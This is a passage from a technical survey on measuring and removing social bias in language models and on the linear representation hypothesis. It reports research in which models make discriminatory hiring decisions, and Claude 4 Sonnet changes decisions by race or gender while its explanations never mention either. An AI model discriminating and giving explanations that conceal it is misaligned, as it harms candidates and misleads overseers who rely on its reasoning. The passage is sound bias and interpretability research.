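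On existing tests that ask about stereotypes openly, GPT-4 appeared almost unbiased. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to decide between two people, it correctly said so 98 percent of the time. The new prompts instead list words such as "wedding" and "office" in random order and ask the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. For groups a and b with stereotyped word sets X_a and X_b, the bias score is

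$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

where N(a, X_a) is the number of words from X_a that the model assigns to a. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities words to "girl" and five of seven science words to "boy". The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no stereotype and 1 a complete one.

In a second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign the weddings workshop to Julia.

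On average, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 topics and made biased decisions for 19. The decisions were less biased than the associations. Claude 3 Opus and one of the Llama 2 models refused some of the decision prompts.

The score doesn't measure how strong an association is. If a model leans only slightly towards "Ben" for "office" but always writes the more likely name, it scores as high as one that leans strongly. GPT-4's answers were less biased when Bai and colleagues instead asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. It said yes to women studying science 91 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the humanities.

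Bai and colleagues also examined whether associations predict decisions. Moving from no association to a complete one multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68, which would raise a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. But GPT-4 completed the association and decision tasks in the same prompt, so its word list was already in the context when it made the decision. The decisions were also similar in content to the associations, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may limit how well the result applies to real uses.

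### Hidden in vectors and hidden in behaviour

Bai and colleagues' result resembles Gonen and Goldberg's, because in both cases a bias disappears on one test and remains on another. But Gonen and Goldberg found information that remained in word vectors after debiasing, without showing that any program used it. Bai and colleagues found stereotyped answers from models that their developers had trained to avoid offensive ones. Nobody had deleted a direction from these models' vectors, and the answers don't show how the models store the associations.

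Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word choices with embedding association scores. They had no access to GPT-4's vectors, so they used two OpenAI embedding models for the scores. The correlation between the two measures was 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 after averaging by stereotype. This shows some overlap, although the measures came from different models. The word choices predicted decisions better than the embedding scores did.

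Researchers can examine both the behaviour and the hidden states of open models. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. This training lowered agreement with openly racist statements from 49.6 to 8.1 percent. But on word association prompts, the share of answers linking "black" rather than "white" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would be neutral.

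To find out why, Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the association prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. In the trained version, the inserted states made "colour" more likely than "race", while in the original version the two were about equally likely. The researchers suggest that the trained model doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism because it doesn't treat the words as being about race.

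They then made race more prominent, the opposite of concept erasure. Replacing the two words' hidden states with states from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the bias from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. Extra training that taught the model to read the words as racial lowered it to 42.4 percent. When they applied this training to all layers, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8 percent of the time on a separate test, up from 0.7 percent. Limiting the training to the early layers reduced this to 3.7 percent.

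These results also complicate the findings about race. When Sun and colleagues replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, they measured a bias of 38.5 percent in the trained 70B model, below the neutral level. Bai and colleagues had likewise found their strongest racial bias with the word "black" and less with African names. Some of the measured racial bias may therefore be an association with the colour. This can't explain the gender results, since "Julia" and "Ben" have no such second meaning.

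### Early attempts to remove bias from sentence vectors

Liang and colleagues adapted projection debiasing to BERT and similar models in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020). Their method, Sent-Debias, mainly changes the 2016 version by putting the gendered word pairs into sentences and estimating the directions from the sentences' vectors. They evaluated it mainly with SEAT, so the reduction they reported is only as reliable as that test. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* argues that these SEAT results are not statistically significant and can't prove that bias fell.

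Meade and colleagues compared Sent-Debias with four other techniques in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) and found that debiasing tends to make a model worse at predicting text. This can distort results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests already in use, which measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. A model that assigns probabilities at random would rate the stereotyped sentence higher half the time, which counts as perfectly unbiased on these tests. A model's bias score can therefore improve just because the model has become worse at predicting text.

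### Editing directions during hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, evaluated their model edits by the decisions the models made. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumé. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, using one of four wordings.

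The bias was small with a short prompt. It grew when the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as a description of the company's culture. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

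Asking the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the bias, but it returned when the prompt said that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview. The explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's race or gender, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open models. At each layer, they averaged the states for texts about each group, r₊ and r₋, and divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation. Scaled to length 1, the result is the direction u. They did this for race and for gender, using short artificial examples instead of the résumés. For one attribute, the edit is

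$$v'=v-\big(v\cdot u-b\big)\,u,\qquad b=\tfrac12\,(r_+\!\cdot u+r_-\!\cdot u)$$

It gives every hidden state the same component along u, halfway between the two groups, for every token and in every layer.

Projection debiasing would set this component to zero, which can move the states far outside their usual range. Suppose the group averages are (7, 2) and (5, 1), and the direction u is (0.71, 0.71). Setting the component along u to zero gives (2.5, −2.5) and (2, −2), which are far from both averages. Setting it to the midpoint between the two groups' values gives (6.25, 1.25) and (5.75, 1.75), which are much closer. In early trials, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers when the component was set to zero.

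The averages in this example still differ after the edit, so a linear classifier could learn something about the group. Unlike LEACE, the method doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. This fits its aim of stopping race and gender from affecting decisions without removing every trace of them from the model.

By this standard the edit worked well, leaving a bias that was usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced a bias towards graduates of historically Black colleges in résumés with no other sign of race, even though Karvonen and Marks had not used colleges to find the directions.

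The side effects varied by model. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With the short prompts, average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose from 53.5 to 67.0 percent, and Mistral's fell from 39.7 to 32.9. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias. For Gemma-3 12B, the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone, because even closing a 12-point gap for race and another for gender, entirely by raising the less favoured groups, would add at most 12 of the 13.5 points.

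This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one Bai and colleagues found, where GPT-4 recommended Black candidates for secretarial jobs and white ones for executive jobs. The tasks differ, since theirs had GPT-4 divide two jobs between two people it had invented, with no instruction against discrimination. A single bias score for a model would hide such differences, as a single WEAT score does.

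### From word lists to decisions

Most of this newer work measures what a model does in a particular task. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how models summarise résumés and rank applicants. Changing a candidate's race led to different summaries more often than changing the gender did. But the ranking models could be just as sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics, so some apparent discrimination may be general instability. A fair test therefore needs neutral changes for comparison. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) proposes adapting experiments that labour economists use on human recruiters, to find out which parts of a profile affect a model's recommendation and whether they count equally for different groups.

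Prompting a model for word associations has the same problem that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found with vectors. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that a model's association of a group with status doesn't reliably predict its decisions. Testing before deployment can also miss biases that arise later. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can develop new biases as they explore their options.

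Researchers have largely stopped using WEAT, direct bias and the clustering test to judge whether a language model is fair, and compare answers and decisions instead. WEAT is still useful for describing the text behind a set of static vectors, a use that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explicitly endorse. Researchers still subtract or reset a demographic direction, but they now judge this method by its effect on decisions and on the model's other abilities.

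## Testing whether a concept is stored as a direction

Karvonen and Marks made a model's hiring decisions less biased by editing one direction for race and one for gender in its hidden states. The edit could work only if the model stored those attributes at least partly as directions. The linear representation hypothesis is the broader claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their hidden states. The gender offset between "king" and "queen" was an early example.

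### From one offset to a general claim

The arithmetic with "king" and "queen" that Tomas Mikolov and two co-authors reported in 2013 was a finding about certain word pairs in a recurrent neural network, an early kind of language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues made a much broader claim in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), describing neural networks as having "features of the input represented as directions in activation space", where activations are the values inside a network, such as hidden states. They pointed out that to say word embeddings have a gender direction, one of their examples, is to make a strong claim about how networks are organised.

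Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the term "linear representation hypothesis" and found 2 papers from 2022, 11 from 2023, 149 from 2024 and 447 from 2025. Many of these papers justify a method by assuming the hypothesis rather than testing it.

In 2024, Lewis Smith pointed out that the 2022 wording has two readings. The strong reading is that every feature a network uses is a direction, which a single counterexample would refute. The weak reading is that some features are directions, which is hard to refute because anyone can reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features.

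### Word pairs as the definition of a concept

Researchers also disagreed about what "linear" means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three senses in the literature:

- **Subspace:** the offsets of all pairs such as king–queen and man–woman lie along one line.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can predict the value of the concept.
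- **Intervention:** adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to a hidden state changes this concept in the output and no other.

The test uses the output layer's softmax, where h is the last hidden state and u_w is the fixed output vector of a word w. Pairs of words that differ in only one respect define a concept. For example, the pairs for the change from male to female include king–queen and man–woman. The concept has a direction g if, for every pair, subtracting the first word's output vector from the second's gives a positive multiple of g.

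The measurement sense then follows from the softmax formula. In the ratio of two probabilities, the sum over the vocabulary cancels, which leaves

$$\log\frac{p(\text{queen}\mid\text{text})}{p(\text{king}\mid\text{text})}=h\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})=\alpha\,(h\cdot g)$$

where α depends on the pair. Suppose g is (1, 0), the king–queen offset is (2, 0) and the man–woman offset is (1, 0). For the hidden state h = (1, 3), the log ratios are 2 and 1. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", it is "queen" with a probability of 88 percent, and if it is "man" or "woman", it is "woman" with a probability of 73 percent. The same direction predicts gender for both pairs.

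A probe trained on labelled texts can end up with a different direction from g. If the French texts in the training data are mostly about men, the probe may use signs of French as evidence that a text is about a man. g doesn't contain this correlation, because it comes only from pairs that differ in gender.

### Steering without side effects

Adding a vector s to the hidden state changes the log ratio for gender by a multiple of s · g, where g is the gender direction, and the log ratio for language by a multiple of s · f, where f is the direction from English to French. A steering vector for gender should leave language unchanged, so it needs a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with f.

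If g measures gender and f measures French, a steering vector that changes only gender must differ from g whenever g and f aren't at right angles. For example, if g is (1, 0) and f is (1, 1), adding g makes female words more likely, but it also makes French words more likely because g · f = 1. Adding s = (1, −1) avoids this side effect, because s · g = 1 and s · f = 0.

Park and colleagues unite the two by changing how angles are calculated. Their causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product of a and b with aᵀMb, where the matrix M makes any two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. In the example, a suitable matrix is

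$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

It gives gᵀMf = 0. Multiplying by M also turns g into (1, −1), the steering vector for gender, and f into (0, 1), a steering vector for French that leaves gender unchanged. Park and colleagues proved that this holds in general if there are enough independent concepts to span the space.

Training doesn't determine the angles between output vectors, so there is no particular reason to compare them with the ordinary dot product. Suppose we multiply every output vector u_w by an invertible matrix A and every last hidden state h by the inverse of A's transpose. Every dot product u_w · h stays the same, and so do the model's predictions, but the cosine between two output vectors can change completely.

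To estimate M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that knowing one concept's value for a random word from the vocabulary reveals little about an independent concept. Under this assumption, one possible choice for M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Using this matrix is equivalent to whitening the vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions) and then taking the ordinary dot product. Park and colleagues acknowledge that other matrices fit the theory and that they have no principle for choosing among them.

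In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, they found directions for gender, translation, plurals and the relation between a country and its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. Their definition also leaves out many concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that truthfulness has no corresponding pair of words, and that a single pair can stand for several concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

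### Right angles are the default

The evidence for this geometry includes the finding that independent concepts are nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

The dot product of two random vectors of length 1, which equals their cosine, is a sum of n terms, where n is the number of coordinates. Each term has an average of zero and a variance of 1/n², so the sum has a variance of about 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n. The model in the 2025 paper, Gemma 2B, has 2,048 coordinates, so a typical cosine between random vectors is about 0.02.

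Whitening makes this worse, because it pushes the vectors of different words towards right angles. If there were as many coordinates as words, it could make them all exactly perpendicular. Any invented category would then fit the part of the theory that says a category is perpendicular to the differences between its members. For example, if a category is represented by the sum of three perpendicular vectors a, b and c, each of length 1, its dot product with a − b is 1 − 1 = 0.

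Golechha and colleagues reran the 2025 experiments using emotions and nonsense categories made of unrelated objects. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, though opposites would be expected to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories showed the same geometry as the animals, as did output vectors with random, untrained values.

The objection means that right angles lose most of their value as evidence, but it doesn't affect the derivation of the measurement sense, which is algebra. It also makes parallel offsets more informative, because random vectors with 300 coordinates typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero, and even the modest agreement between word2vec's inflectional offsets is well outside that range.

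### Offsets that are only partly parallel

In Park and colleagues' definition, offsets are either exactly parallel or not. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, instead measure how close the offsets are to parallel. For a small linear network that learns two concepts, shape and colour, they calculated the cosine between the square–circle offset for red objects and the one for blue objects.

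This cosine depends on a ratio ν. Its denominator is the strength of the coordinate for shape. Its numerator is the strength of a coordinate that groups red squares with blue circles, a meaningless combination. The cosine is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The made-up table of word counts for king, queen, man and woman had such a coordinate too, with a strength of 0.3 compared with 0.5 for gender. That gives ν = 0.6 and a cosine of 0.25, the value calculated there directly. At the end of training, the network reaches

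$$\cos=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

where ν_x is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the outputs the network has to learn. The offsets become exactly parallel if either ratio is zero. In a deep image network, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

A probe trained on one group of words is less accurate on another if the offsets in the two groups are only partly parallel. Suppose a gender probe is trained on royal words and tested on ordinary words, whose male and female averages are four standard deviations apart. Yang and colleagues' approximation gives an error rate of about 2 percent if the offsets are parallel, 16 percent if their cosine is 0.5, and 31 percent if it is 0.25.

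### Steering with a difference of averages

Researchers compute most steering vectors by averaging a model's hidden states over texts that have the concept and subtracting the average over texts that don't, which is simpler than using the causal inner product. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to use the resulting vector.

If the two averages are (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, their difference is (2, 0), which has the direction (1, 0).

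1. **Adding** (2, 0) to a state without the concept moves (1, 1) to (3, 1).
2. **Deleting** the component along the direction sends both averages to (0, 1). This is the subtraction Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors in 2016.
3. **Switching** subtracts the component twice, which sends (3, 1) to (−3, 1).

The last result overshoots, because the state without the concept is at (1, 1). Deletion also moves both averages further than necessary. LEACE is the smallest linear change that equalises the class averages. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that deletion is a special case of LEACE, but only if the states average zero and vary equally in all directions. Their corrected switch reflects each state about the overall average. If both groups are the same size, that average is (2, 1), and the switch swaps (3, 1) and (1, 1) exactly.

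### A claim that an experiment can refute

In September 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed replacing the general hypothesis with separate claims, each about one feature in one setting. For each claim, researchers would have to specify the model, layer, feature and distribution of texts, and whether the claim is about how a representation is formed or how it is used.

For formation, let h(x) be the hidden state for text x at the chosen layer and y(x) the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and some vector b satisfy

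$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\;y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

The loss ℓ penalises wrong predictions, and ε is the largest average loss that the experimenter accepts. The average covers the whole distribution of texts, so a good fit on a small sample isn't enough. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear classifier can usually separate a thousand examples even if the labels are random.

Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the part of the hidden state that represents the feature and checks whether the model's output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. A probe can't show this, because the hidden state may contain information that the model's later computation doesn't use.

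The definition still lets experimenters choose ε and the intervention, so two teams could reach different conclusions about the same model. But it requires them to state those choices.

### Black and white, mine and yours

A model trained on the board game Othello shows how much this test depends on the choice of feature. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small GPT-style model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without telling it that there was a board. Non-linear probes could recover the board position from the model's hidden states, but linear probes did poorly.

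That looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same model to tell whether a square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move ("mine") or held an opponent's disc ("yours"). The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent at four of the model's eight layers, numbered from 0. Always guessing the most likely colour for each square and turn is right 61.8 percent of the time.

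| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black or white | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black or white | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine or yours | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Linear, mine or yours, untrained model | 37.0 | 33.9 | 34.8 | 34.4 |

Whether a linear test succeeds can depend on how the data are labelled. Suppose a disc's first coordinate is 1 if it belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and its second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Black discs are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates black discs from white ones, but the first coordinate alone separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

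The new labels had a justification independent of the test results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. Without an independent justification, relabelling a feature after a failed test could rescue the hypothesis from any evidence.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They took 1,000 unfinished games and added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states at every layer, to simulate a disc changing colour. Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it. Earlier work needed several rounds of optimisation to reach a similar figure, 0.12. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average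 fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

However, the model doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find correct moves. Towards the end of a game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may suffice when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

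In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy using an unsupervised method, so the result doesn't depend on one small network.

### Circles, spirals and spokes

Other features are not well described as single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to answer questions that require adding days or months. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, the numbers in two-digit addition lie along a spiral. An older kind of recurrent network stored the position of a token in concentric layers.

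These cases refute the strong form if a feature has to be one direction, but they count less against it if a feature may occupy a plane. When the seven days lie on a circle, a straight line can separate Wednesday from the other six, so a linear probe can detect Wednesday. Two linear outputs can give a day's position on the circle, but no single linear output can number the days from one to seven and also keep Sunday next to Monday. Word counts alone can produce such circles, so finding one doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate.

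A model can arrange concepts in a circle without every point on the circle having a meaning. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle of days reflects continuous time, with the early hours of a day closer to the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by moving a weekday's hidden state around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them, as if there were seven separate states.

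The next test used sentences of the form "It was 3 pm on Monday", with 22 different hours. The hour shifted a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state around the circle had almost no effect on the model's prediction of the hour at which a train leaves. Moving it in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The position on the circle therefore varies slightly with the time of day, but the model doesn't appear to use this variation.

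Some researchers count curved paths as support for the hypothesis. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (Freenor and Alvarez, 2025) modelled changes such as negating a sentence as rotations on a sphere. Across seven languages and three embedding models, the predicted vectors for negated sentences had an average cosine of 0.79 with the real ones. The paper treats arcs on the sphere as the counterpart of straight lines, so its result supports a different claim from the one contradicted by the circular arrangement of weekdays.

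### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that such disagreements are unavoidable because the hypothesis is a family of claims. Each claim depends on which changes to the vectors count as only a different description of the same representation.

Suppose we double the first coordinate of every hidden state and adjust the next layer so that the model's output stays the same. The steering vector (1, −1) must become (2, −1) to have the same effect, and the probe (1, 0) must become (0.5, 0) to give the same readings. Steering vectors and probes are therefore different kinds of object, even though both are stored as lists of numbers, and converting one into the other requires first choosing how to measure angles. The causal inner product is one such choice.

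Parallel offsets stay parallel after this doubling, and a linear probe can still decode any concept it could decode before. Cosines and vector lengths can change, so claims about them make sense only if the allowed changes are restricted, for example to rotations. At some points inside an attention head, the model's design permits changes that alter every angle without affecting the output, so cosines there depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights the model happens to have.

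A study can switch between claims. Yao and colleagues cite a paper on how chat models refuse harmful requests, in which researchers added a "refusal" vector to hidden states in one experiment and projected it out in another. The vector's length matters when it is added but not when it is projected out, so the experiments tested different things. Both worked, and the refusal paper presented them as evidence for a single direction.

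Different methods can also give different results on the same hidden states. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 30 characters and tried to identify the character from the hidden state. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, a linear probe scored 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B, while a method based on the cosine with the nearest examples scored 0.77. For Qwen 3 8B, the scores were 0.73 and 0.56. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no linear representation.

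### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

The derivation from king and queen works only for the last hidden state, because that is the only place where the log ratio of two words' probabilities equals a dot product. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show that the softmax and the usual training loss favour directions, which explains why training should produce them. Their model is also limited to the last hidden state. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) offers another derivation that connects offsets, probes and steering, and Lee and colleagues count it among the theories about the last layer.

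Experiments mostly find the clearest directions before the last layer. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. Probes for the location of places and the dates of events stop improving about halfway through the model. A study of six features, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, got its best results at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Researchers have also found non-linear representations most often in the last layer.

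Part of the theory applies to any layer. If a probe measures a feature as h · v, adding cv to the hidden state h raises the reading by c‖v‖². But the theory doesn't predict how adding this vector at a middle layer affects the output, because the hidden state then goes through further non-linear steps.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that late hidden states drop facts about the current word to make room for the next one. That would explain why facts are easier to read in earlier layers, but not why they are stored as directions there, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. A paper that cites Park and colleagues to justify a probe at layer 15 is therefore relying on a proof about a different layer.

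### Measuring a concept and controlling it

Gonen and Goldberg had made a similar distinction for static embeddings, arguing that the gender direction measures a word's bias but does not determine it. Their evidence concerns what Lee and colleagues call formation, because it shows that gender could also be decoded from other directions. A table of word vectors does no computation, so testing use required a separate program, such as Dawkins's coreference system.

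With a language model, researchers can test directly whether the model uses a concept by deleting the concept's direction and checking whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the model may not use the concept, or it may use another direction for it that the deletion missed. A large effect can also mislead, as in the concept scrubbing experiments, if the edit produces hidden states unlike those the model normally produces. The Othello edits avoid this problem better than most, since the model's answers changed to match the legal moves on a specific altered board instead of just getting worse.

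A test for a gender direction should first specify which feature is meant. Lee and colleagues contrast two studies. Park and colleagues studied nouns such as "king" and "queen" in the last layer of Llama 2, while a study of Claude 3 Sonnet used sentences such as one about asking a nurse a question and found a feature for gender bias in a middle layer. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" need not affect the gender a model associates with nurses. Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment comes closer to testing whether models use directions for bias, because it measured how editing the directions changed the models' decisions.
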